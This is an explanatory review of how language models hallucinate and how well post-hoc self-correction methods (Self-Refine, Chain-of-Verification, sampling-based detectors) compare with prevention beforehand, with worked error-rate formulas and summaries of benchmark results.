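# Correcting hallucinations after generation or preventing them beforehand: what works in language models, and what it costs

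## What is being compared, and how are hallucinations counted?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking a likely continuation of the text so far. The result reads fluently whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact although it is false or the model's sources do not support it. Developers can check and rewrite a draft after the model has written it, which is called post-hoc correction, or they can try to prevent hallucinations beforehand by giving the model evidence or changing how it generates text. Many comparisons do not show which timing works better, because the methods also differ in other ways. The "hallucination rates" reported in two papers may also measure different things.

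### False, unsupported, or both

Factuality is a statement's agreement with the world, and faithfulness is its agreement with the documents that the model received or cites. A statement can easily have one without the other. Suppose a user pastes in a bookseller's blurb that dates *Pride and Prejudice* to 1815 and asks when the novel appeared. The answer "1815" is faithful to the blurb but factually wrong, since the novel came out in 1813. If the model adds that Jane Austen was born in Hampshire, the addition is factually correct but unfaithful, because nothing in the blurb supports it. A checker that uses only the blurb will accept the false date and flag the true birthplace, while one that uses an encyclopedia will do the reverse.

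The field's terms don't help much here, because papers define "extrinsic" hallucination differently. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), uses "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the source document and "extrinsic" for output that adds something the source does not contain, even if it is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the training data or external reality. The Hampshire remark is therefore a hallucination under the first definition but not an error under the second.

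### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, a group from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace guessing to two stages of a model's development. In pretraining, the first stage, developers fit the model to a huge body of text. They argue that any such model can also be used to classify statements, by labeling a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability and invalid otherwise. The rate at which the model generates errors is then at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. The classifier does well on spelling because spelling follows patterns. It does worse on birthdays, which follow no pattern, because the model learns little from a date that appears only once, in an obituary.

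For arbitrary facts of this kind, the lower bound on the hallucination rate is about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations seen only once to estimate how much remained unseen. The result assumes a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match actual frequencies, and it holds even if the training text contains no errors.

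Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks (nine of the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined) give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with a chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake, which is three points at *t* = 0.75. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal successor to that preprint, calls a prompt that states its scoring rule an "open rubric".

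Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models follow such a rule, using 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At *t* = 0.75, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention, the share of questions the model declines to answer, from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one percentage point. The four frontier models that Kalai's group tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, so the failure may be limited to small models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises a different objection, that the theory names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but does not separate them by experiment.

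A stronger thesis, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) attributes to Xu and colleagues, is that no language model can avoid hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues answer that a question-and-answer database with a calculator attached never hallucinates if it outputs "I don't know" to everything else. That is true, but such a system answers very few questions. The difficulty is being right often while rarely declining to answer, and a count of errors alone doesn't show how often a system declines.

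### Timing and information are separate choices

A method can act before the model writes, while it writes, or after a draft exists. At each stage, it can either rely on what is stored in the model's parameters or bring in outside information, such as search results or database records. Each of these six combinations has at least one established method.

| | Information from the model itself | Information from outside |
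|---|---|---|
| Before writing | Open-rubric prompt: states how errors count | Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): searches first and puts the documents in the prompt |
| While writing | DoLa: contrasts the model's early and late layers to choose each token | FLARE: searches when the upcoming sentence contains low-confidence tokens |
| After writing | Self-Refine: the model criticises and rewrites its own draft | CRITIC: the model revises its draft after consulting tools |

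Existing surveys tend to sort methods along one of these axes. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, define prevention as a change to training or its data and mitigation as an improvement to output that already exists. Self-Refine and CRITIC both count as mitigation under that definition, though only CRITIC can use information from outside the model. Alansari and Luqman define retrieval-based methods by their dependence on external knowledge, which covers both RAG and a lookup after the draft.

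Whether a method acts "before" or "after" also depends on the reference point. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, presents a gate that blocks unsupported answers before output as an alternative to correcting them afterwards. But the gate generates three answers, rephrases the question and compares the replies, so it acts after the model has written several drafts, though before the user sees anything. The draft is the better reference point for comparing cost and mechanism, so this gate counts as acting afterwards.

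Self-Refine and RAG are in opposite corners of the table, so comparing them changes both timing and information. If RAG leaves half as many false statements, we can't tell whether the earlier intervention or the documents made the difference. A test of timing has to give both methods the same evidence, one before the draft and the other after it. To test the effect of evidence, researchers have to keep the rewriting step and vary only whether the model can look anything up.

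Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, come close to this design. They gave four models 528 chemistry and materials prompts under several conditions. In one, the model criticised its draft without tools. In another, it received reference facts before answering. In a third, called gated correction, software checked the draft against databases and supplied a reference value only when a check failed. The third condition differs from the first in the evidence used to revise the draft, and from the second in when the model receives reference data. The timing comparison is imperfect because the second condition supplied facts on every prompt and the third only on flagged ones.

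### Three causes of error

A model may give a wrong answer because it never learned the fact, because it learned the fact but recalls it unreliably, or because it misread a document it was given that contains the fact. A single wrong answer looks much the same in all three cases.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a way to tell the first two apart without looking inside the model. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested storage by giving a model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears and having it complete the statement or answer a question about it. They tested recall by asking about the same fact without the article, in two phrasings and in both directions (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). Frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had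 stored 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 25–33% of them when they answered directly. Intermediate reasoning before the answer ("thinking") recovered 40–65% of the facts that thinking-optimised models had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of those they had not stored.

Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of Wikipedia pages, but could directly recall only 63.3% of the stored ones, compared with 84.6% for the most-read fifth. This qualifies the explanation based on weak traces, because rarity seems to impair access more than storage, at least for facts prominent enough to be in Wikipedia. The experiment does not cover harder cases, such as a birthday that appears in a single obituary.

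Some of the harder cases come from chemistry. Polat and colleagues sampled eight answers per question and selected one. For formation energies (the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements), this cut errors from 31% to 21% of the answers given, because the right value was often among the eight. For the formulas of rare compounds, they report that the samples scattered across different values and none was correct. The scatter was a useful warning of an error, but selecting among the samples could not correct it.

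Models can also make errors by misreading the prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3". A search would not have helped, because the prompt contained everything needed. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

The right remedy depends on the cause of the hallucination. If the model never learned a fact, it needs outside evidence or should say that it doesn't know. If it learned the fact but recalls it unreliably, more thinking or repeated sampling may help. If it misread a document, it needs to compare its answer with the text. Rechecking an answer without new evidence can therefore help in the last two cases but is unlikely to help in the first.

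### Counting errors and lost answers

A model's measured error rate depends on the unit counted. Researchers often split long answers into atomic claims, single statements that a checker can judge one at a time. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) checks each claim in research reports written by AI agents against the documents the reports cite. This measures faithfulness, so a claim that copies an error from its source passes. Kalai and colleagues instead count a response with one or more falsehoods as a single error. A biography with 40 claims, one of them false, has an error rate of 2.5% when counted by claim and 100% when counted by response.

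Short factual questions are simpler. SimpleQA, a benchmark from OpenAI, sorts each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the benchmark's own items are faulty, so small differences near the top of the scale mean little. Two error rates follow from the three outcomes:

- Error given commitment is the share of wrong answers among those in which the model committed itself: wrong / (right + wrong).
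- Intention-to-treat error is the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly or did not answer: (wrong + unanswered) / all. The name comes from clinical trials, where analysts count every patient they enrolled, including those who never took the drug.

They can move in opposite directions. Take 100 questions and a method that makes the model more cautious:

| | Without the method | With the method |
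|---|---|---|
| Right | 62 | 57 |
| Wrong | 18 | 1 |
| Unanswered | 20 | 42 |
| Error given commitment | 18/80 = 22.5% | 1/58 = 1.7% |
| Intention-to-treat error | 38/100 = 38% | 43/100 = 43% |

The method nearly eliminates hallucination by the first measure but makes the system worse by the second, since users get five fewer right answers. Whether to adopt it depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *L* points, giving up 5 right answers to avoid 17 wrong ones raises the score whenever *L* is above 5/17, or about 0.3. The penalty is easily that high in medicine, but a pub quiz has no penalty for wrong guesses, so the method would lower the score there.

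The numbers are modeled on a real result. In the chemistry experiment, Polat and colleagues found that supplying the correct reference facts beforehand cut error given commitment on molecular formulas from 22% to 0.3%. But intention-to-treat error rose from about 37% (calculated from their commitment and accuracy rates) to 43%, because 42% of the replies contained no answer that the grading software could score. The correct formula did appear in 65% of those unscored replies, but not in the form the software required. A human reader would have accepted many of them, so much of the apparent abstention was due to the software.

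OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports a clearer case in which the choice of measure reverses the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. Error given commitment, the share of attempted answers that are wrong, is 76% for o4-mini and 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Intention-to-treat error, which also counts abstentions as errors, is 76% and 78%, respectively.

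Studies also define accuracy differently. Hintsanen counts a correct abstention as accurate, while SimpleQA's accuracy gives no credit for declining. By Hintsanen's measure, GPT-4o scores 98% on a 50-item test when told to abstain if evidence is lacking, and it declines 82% of the items. Most of those items were built so that declining was the right response.

Post-hoc correction needs measures of its own, because a rewrite can also spoil a good answer. The recovery rate *r* is the share of initially wrong answers that the revision makes right, and the harm rate *h* is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. If *e* is the error rate before revision, and the model commits itself both times, the rate afterwards is

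*e*′ = *e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*h*.

When a separate check decides what to rewrite, *r* is detection recall (the share of wrong claims that the check flags) multiplied by repair success (the share of flagged wrong claims that become right). Polat and colleagues calculate recovery this way. If the check finds half the errors, recovery can't exceed 50%, however good the repairs are.

The formula also shows why strong models are hard to improve by revision. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. If revision fixes 3 of the 10 errors (a recovery rate of 30%) but spoils 4 of the 90 right answers (a harm rate of under 5%), the model ends up with 11 errors instead of 10.

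## How does a model check and rewrite its own draft?

A model has to find an error in its draft before it can fix it, and the best-known methods differ mainly in how they search for errors. In Self-Refine, the model critiques the draft. In Chain-of-Verification, it answers factual questions about the draft. Sampling methods compare the draft with other answers the model gives to the same prompt. None of these methods uses an outside source.

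### Self-Refine: critique, then rewrite

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used separate prompts to have a single model write a draft, comment on it, and rewrite it using the comments. The feedback prompt contains example comments that identify the phrase to change and suggest a change.

```
draft = model(writing prompt, task)
history = [draft]
repeat up to 4 times:
    feedback = model(feedback prompt, task, draft)
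    if feedback meets the stopping rule: stop
    add feedback to history
    draft = model(rewriting prompt, task, history)
    add draft to history
return draft
```

The stopping rule depends on the task. It can use a score that the model includes in its feedback, for instance. The history shows the model its earlier attempts so that it doesn't repeat them.

In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis, and the draft reply calls it a great way to socialise and stay active. The feedback is that the reply contains no information about the game. The rewrite mentions quick reflexes and asks whether the user has played before. The new reply is better, but improving it didn't require checking any facts, and the same was true of most of the seven test tasks. The table gives GPT-4's scores.

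| Task | What the score measures | Draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a review's sentiment | Preference of judges | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Dialogue replies | Preference of judges | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Inventing acronyms | Preference of judges | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Share of well-named variables | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Making code faster | Share of programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
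| Sentences with required words | Share of words covered | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| School maths problems | Share of right answers | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Madaan and colleagues report an average gain of about 20 percentage points, but this is weak evidence about hallucination. Only the maths task measured whether answers were right, and the score on that task barely changed. None of the tasks tested knowledge of facts about the world.

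The maths runs show problems with both detecting errors and correcting them. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" on 94% of the problems, although about 25% of its answers were wrong. Even if all its other comments had identified wrong answers, it would have flagged only about a quarter of its errors. In another run, the researchers told GPT-3.5 which answers were wrong, and it rewrote only those, so it couldn't spoil any correct ones. Its accuracy rose from 64.1% to 68.9%, which means it corrected only about 13% of its errors.

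Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failed revisions of code and maths. In 33% of them the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it proposed a wrong fix. In only 6% did the model rewrite the draft badly despite good feedback. Later tests of self-correction have had mixed results. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found the most consistent gains where a model can check its answer against explicit constraints. A birthday or a place name has no such constraints to check against.

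### Chain-of-Verification: question the draft

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, replaced the open-ended critique with factual questions. One model carries out all four steps:

1. It drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the draft's claims.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft, taking the answers into account.

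ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton when asked for politicians born in New York City, but when asked separately where Clinton was born, it correctly answered Chicago. The fourth step can use that answer to remove her from the list.

The method depends on this gap between what a model writes in a long answer and what it can recall when asked directly. On list questions of the same form, only about 17% of the people that Meta's Llama 65B named belonged on the list, but it answered about 70% of the questions about individual people correctly. The two percentages count different things, so they don't show how much improvement to expect. A likely reason for the gap is the direction of the question. Biographies state where a person was born, while few texts list everyone born in a given city. "Where was Clinton born?" therefore follows the direction in which the fact usually appears in training text,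 and Calderon and colleagues found that recall fails more often when a question reverses that direction.

Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several ways to carry out the third step. In the joint variant, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft still in its prompt. In the two-step variant, the answering prompt contains all the questions but not the draft. The factored variant gives each question its own prompt, so that the answers can't influence one another either. For biographies, they also added a cross-check to the factored variant, in which the model compares each answer with the original claim and labels the claim consistent, partly consistent or inconsistent before rewriting the draft.

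Hiding the draft matters because a language model's next word depends on everything in its prompt. If the prompt includes a draft that gives New York as Clinton's birthplace, the model is more likely to repeat that error when checking where Clinton was born. The rewriting prompt for biographies also introduces the answers with the words "From another source", although the same model wrote them.

All results below are for Llama 65B, a 2023 model that had not been trained to follow instructions and worked from a few examples in its prompt. The list columns give the share of listed items that were correct. The biography column gives FActScore, the share of single-fact claims that an automatic checker finds supported by reference text.

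| Variant | Lists from Wikidata | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | not reported |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factored with cross-check | not reported | not reported | 71.4% |

The variants that hide the draft did better than the joint one on every task. Also splitting up the questions made little difference on lists. On the Wikidata test, which had only 56 questions, the two-step and factored variants differed by about six wrong names in total.

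The two-step variant removed about three quarters of the wrong names on the Wikidata lists, but also about a third of the right ones. Wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per question, and right names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Over the whole test, wrong names fell from roughly 165 to 38, and right names from roughly 33 to 21.

The results were better for biographies. The cross-check reduced them from an average of 16.6 facts to 12.3. As a rough estimate from multiplying these averages by the FActScores, unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported facts fell only from 9.3 to 8.8. On 418 short questions with several answers each, the factored variant raised the share of right answers found from 38% to 46%, so revision can add facts as well as delete them.

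These gains came from a model that had many errors to correct. Polat and colleagues found no comparable benefit when they ran Chain-of-Verification on 2026 models in chemistry.

The wording of the questions matters too. On the Wikipedia-category lists, factored checking reached 22% with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. When asked for the birthday of the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida, ChatGPT correctly answered 29 July 1957, but it said yes when asked whether the date was 27 July. A yes/no question puts the draft's claim back into the prompt, which the factored variant was designed to avoid.

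Starting a new session is not enough to get the same protection. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compared review in the original session with review in a fresh session that lacked the conversation that produced the text. The fresh reviewer found 48% of factual errors and the same-session reviewer found 50%, but the study did not test this difference for significance. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) notes that a reanalysis also left the overall comparison unresolved. The fresh reviewer still reads the draft, whereas a model answering a factored question never sees it.

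### Repeated sampling: look for disagreement

A language model picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The answers should agree if the model has learned the fact well and may differ if it hasn't, so sampling methods treat disagreement as a sign of possible hallucination.

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) drew 20 more samples from the prompt that had produced the draft, then compared each sentence of the draft with each sample. They tried five ways of comparing, from counting rare words to using a model trained to spot contradictions. In the most accurate, they asked a language model whether the sample supported the sentence, and scored "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. The sentence's inconsistency score is the average over the samples, so a sentence that 15 of the 20 samples fail to support scores 0.75.

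They tested the scores on 238 Wikipedia-style biographies by GPT-3, after labelling all 1,908 sentences by hand for accuracy. About 73% of the sentences contained an error, so flagging every sentence would have done quite well. A harder test was to find the seriously false sentences in biographies that were not entirely made up. On a scale that combines precision and recall, where random ranking scores 30 and perfect ranking 100, the best variant scored 53. Comparing the sentences with the first paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article, instead of with the samples, raised the score to 65.

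Semantic entropy measures the same kind of disagreement, but over meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, extended it to longer texts. The system samples about ten answers to a question. It puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. It then calculates

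SE = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*),

where *p*(*c*) is the probability of cluster *c*, which the simplest version estimates as the share of samples in the cluster. If all ten answers mean the same, the entropy is 0. If all ten differ, it is ln 10, or about 2.3.

A biography needs more preparation, because two samples may differ only in which parts of a life they describe. Farquhar and colleagues split the text into atomic claims and had a model write questions for each claim to answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and averaged the entropy over each claim's questions.

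Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so random scores would give 0.5.

When a model gives different answers to the same question, its answers are arbitrary. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Farquhar and colleagues call such errors confabulations and distinguish them from errors that a model makes every time, for example because its training data contained a common misconception. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said that the method won't catch consistent mistakes.

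The share of hallucinations that a model repeats consistently varies widely. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama 3 model repeated about 12% of its hallucinations on one question set word for word in all ten samples. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measured how many of the queries that led to hallucinations had all their samples in one cluster, which makes semantic entropy exactly zero. The share ranged from 39% on ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries.

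Consistency checks can catch errors about rare facts. One caught 86% of the errors in formulas for rare compounds, where Polat and colleagues found that the model's sampled answers differed from one another.

Detecting an error this way doesn't give the model the right answer. When Polat's group added a consistency check to their database verifier for formation energies, the share of errors detected rose from 19% to about 94%, but the error rate did not improve. The check raised many false alarms, flagging 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values. It also provided no reference value, and only 46% of the flagged answers were right after the model tried again.

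### One draft with two errors

Suppose a model writes this draft about an invented engineer and her lighthouse: "Elsa Marling was born in Bristol. Her best-known work, the Carrow Point lighthouse, opened in 1902." Both sentences are false. The lighthouse opened in 1904, a date that appeared several times in the training data but that the model recalls unreliably. Marling was born in Swansea, but her birthplace never appeared in the training data.

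| Method | Opening year (unreliable recall) | Birthplace (never learned) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | Can catch and fix it, if 1904 comes up in the critique | Can raise a doubt; can delete the claim but not correct it |
| Chain-of-Verification, factored | Can catch and fix it, if the separate answer is 1904 | Can catch it, if the separate answer is not Bristol; can delete the claim but not correct it |
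| SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy | Can flag it; no fix | Can flag it, if the samples disagree; no fix |

Self-Refine is the least likely to correct the opening year. Its loop doesn't require the model to recall the date again, and a smoothly written draft tends to get feedback that nothing is wrong. Chain-of-Verification makes the model recall the date by asking, in a prompt that doesn't contain "1902", when the lighthouse opened. If the model answers 1904, it can use the right date in the rewrite, but if it answers 1902 again, the false claim looks confirmed.

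The model might answer "Cardiff" to the birthplace question when the draft says Bristol. The conflict means at least one answer is wrong, and a rewrite that keeps only consistent claims will drop the sentence. A less careful rewrite will replace Bristol with Cardiff, which is also wrong. The same mechanism can delete true claims, because a wrong verification answer will conflict with a correct draft. That may be why the Wikidata lists lost a third of their correct names.

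Suppose that ten fresh samples give 1902 six times and 1904 four times, and Bristol six times and Cardiff four times. Four of the ten samples fail to support each sentence, so SelfCheckGPT scores both at 0.4. Semantic entropy is also the same for both, at 0.67, even though the samples include the right year but not the right birthplace. A majority vote would keep the error in both cases. If all ten samples had given Bristol, the wrong birthplace would have passed both checks with a score of zero.

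Researchers who know the right answers can tell the two kinds of error apart. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked a model each question again in up to 30 paraphrases, varying the instructions and sampling settings. If the model answered any version correctly, they called the error a semantic illusion, which would include the error about the opening year. If it answered none correctly and never expressed doubt, they called the error a confabulation, nearly the reverse of Farquhar's usage. About ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable labels. When they re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the methods meant to correct errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

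Even a semantic illusion can be hard to repair. For the typical question of that kind, a Gemma model answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly, and a Llama model only 13%. Asking once more with a paraphrase would usually have produced another error, and without the answer key a system can't tell which paraphrases led to correct answers.

A flag on Marling's birthplace is still useful, because the system can do something other than ask again. Farquhar and colleagues suggest declining to answer, warning the user, or searching for the missing fact.

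## Does a second pass without new evidence remove factual errors?

Research so far suggests that a second pass without new evidence removes few factual errors and can turn correct answers into wrong ones. Most of the published gains come from puzzles and maths problems, where a model can check its own work.

### The break-even point

Suppose a model gets a share *A* of questions right before revision. With a recovery rate *r* for the wrong answers and a harm rate *h* for the right ones, the change in accuracy is

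Δ = (1 − *A*)*r* − *A h*.

Setting Δ to zero gives the break-even accuracy, *r*/(*r* + *h*). Revision raises accuracy only if the model starts below that point.

If a second pass corrects 40% of wrong answers (the recovery rate) and spoils 4% of right ones (the harm rate), a model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 16 points from corrections and loses 2.4 from spoiled answers, a net gain of 13.6. A model that starts at 95% gains 2.0 points and loses 3.8, a net loss of 1.8. The break-even accuracy is about 91% and depends only on the ratio of the two rates. A model that is already right 99% of the time improves only if its recovery rate is more than 99 times its harm rate.

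A strong model can be so close to the break-even point that revision barely improves its accuracy. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, a benchmark of self-correction methods, and tested Chain-of-Verification with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on HotpotQA, whose questions each combine facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The recovery rate was 52.1% and the harm rate 6.7%, so revision would break even at a first-pass accuracy of 88.6%. Claude's first-pass accuracy was 88.3%, so at those rates revision would add only 0.2 points. This comparison is rough because the researchers measured the rates on a pool of answers from several models.

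### Feedback that gives the answer away

Early papers on self-correction reported steady gains, though some of those gains depended on the answer key. According to Stav and colleagues' summary, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) disputed the gains, finding that models often fail to improve their reasoning without outside feedback, and *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, argued that impractical set-ups and unfair comparisons had inflated many results.

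The formula shows how much an answer key can distort a result. If a loop uses the key to decide when to stop, the model never revises a right answer, so the harm rate is zero and the change in accuracy is (1 − *A*)*r*, which can't be negative. In the example above, the model that starts at 95% would gain 2.0 points instead of losing 1.8. Telling a model that its answer is wrong also eliminates an option. On a yes/no question, this reveals the right answer, and on a question with four options, it raises the chance of a correct blind guess from one in four to one in three.

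Loops of this kind are still in use. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) tested a small Qwen model on HotpotQA with an evaluator that checked each answer against the reference answer and let the model retry only after a failure. A deployed system has no reference answer. CorrectBench's test of Reflexion may have the same problem, since the sample transcript that Tie's group printed ends with a message telling the model that its answer is correct.

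Small models gain little from a second pass, even when they can use the right answer to diagnose their errors. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong solutions to maths and logic problems, together with the right answers. Each model had to write itself a hint that didn't reveal the answer, then try the problem again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, although the models retried only problems they had got wrong and so couldn't change right answers to wrong ones. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan conclude that a model that can't diagnose its error when shown the answer is unlikely to do so without it. That is reasonable for models of this size, but they tested no larger ones.

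### What happened in 29 open models

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models answer questions and then double-check their own answers without an answer key. The questions came from BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), GSM8K (school maths problems) and Corr2Cause (whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim). Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

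Four of the results show how the starting point and the two rates interact. The break-even column applies the formula to Zhang's counts.

| Model and test | Right at first | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
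| Olmo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |

The two Llama models fixed the same share of their errors. The smaller one gained 25.5 points despite a much higher harm rate, because it had few right answers to lose. Olmo fixed a smaller share of its errors than either Llama model but still gained, because it kept nearly all its right answers unchanged.

The largest gain in the table probably overstates how well the model corrected its reasoning. In Zhang's runs, Llama 3.1 8B initially got 17% of the GSM8K problems right, but Tie and colleagues measured 82% for the same model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures are 22% and 90%. Zhang counts an answer as wrong if the software can't extract it, and at least one of the GSM8K runs capped the output at 256 tokens. Many of the first answers may have been cut off or badly formatted, and the second pass may have repaired the format.

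The wording of the instruction also matters. In a separate comparison of five instructions on BoolQ, all five lowered the average accuracy of 11 models. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, while stronger encouragement to switch answers made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. But a cautious instruction can also prevent corrections. A smaller Olmo model, told to keep its answer to a GSM8K problem unless it could identify a concrete contradiction, kept every answer that the software could read and had 533 right answers both before and after the second pass.

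Zhang also tried learned gates, small classifiers that use features of the first answer, such as its format and the model's confidence, to decide whether to request a revision. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it always revised, but rose to 86.0% with a gate. On Corr2Cause, a gate for Qwen3-Coder-30B left accuracy at 56.1%, although always revising would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't show, for every result, that the gate was tested on questions that weren't used to build it. The 86.0% may therefore be too high.

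None of the three test sets measures factual recall. BoolQ comes closest to testing hallucination, but it supplies a passage with each question, so most errors are misreadings. Rereading the passage could in principle fix those, but most models did worse after a second pass.

### Gains where the model can check its answer

Stav and colleagues had five models revise their answers to logic puzzles that involve finding true and false values that satisfy every condition in a formula. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions. Revision removed an average of 66% of the errors, and at most 2.1% of all answers changed from right to wrong. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 35% to 65%.

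Two other language models rated each task in BBEH, a collection of reasoning tasks, for how easily a solver could check an answer. Revision helped more on tasks with higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.65). It also helped more on tasks that needed more reasoning, though this correlation was weaker (0.54). On tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending a film, revision barely improved the results or made them worse.

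The closest the study came to testing factual knowledge was with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert-level knowledge and reasoning. All five models improved slightly, two of them significantly, but revision also changed many right answers to wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11% of the questions right at first, then lost about three quarters of those answers in revision. It still finished at 13.5% because revision corrected its answers to another 11% of the questions. Three other models lost more than half of their right answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the five, lost 27% of its right answers and rose from 34.2% to 35.4% overall, which was not a significant change.

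Guessing again can produce a similar pattern. If a model replaces every answer with a random choice among *k* options, its recovery rate is 1/*k* and its harm rate is 1 − 1/*k*. The break-even accuracy is then 1/*k*, the expected score from guessing. A model that starts below chance will tend to gain from any reshuffling of its answers, so a gain from a very low baseline is weak evidence that it can find errors.

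### CorrectBench and its low baseline

In CorrectBench, Self-Refine raised average accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. The starting average was below the 25% expected from guessing, since GPQA questions have four options. Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, scored 9.9% before correction. Scores that low suggest a fault in the test, such as prompts that left out the options or grading that failed to recognise right answers.

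A comparison within CorrectBench supports this. Another method, RCI, also prompts the model to find problems in its answer and improve it, but starts from a short instruction with no worked examples, much like the baseline. It gained only 1.4 points on GPQA. The sample prompts for Self-Refine include nine worked examples for the first draft alone, so its drafts may have been better than the baseline answers before any revision. Without a score for those drafts, the 22-point gain can't count as evidence that revision helps.

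The gain on HotpotQA is smaller but more plausible. Self-Refine raised the average score by 4.7 points, from 80.8% to 85.5%. Asking the models to think step by step, with no second pass, raised it by 2.5 points, so revision may account for only about half of the improvement. RCI lowered the average by 1.1 points. Each model answered only about 100 questions, and Tie and colleagues give no error bars for these scores.

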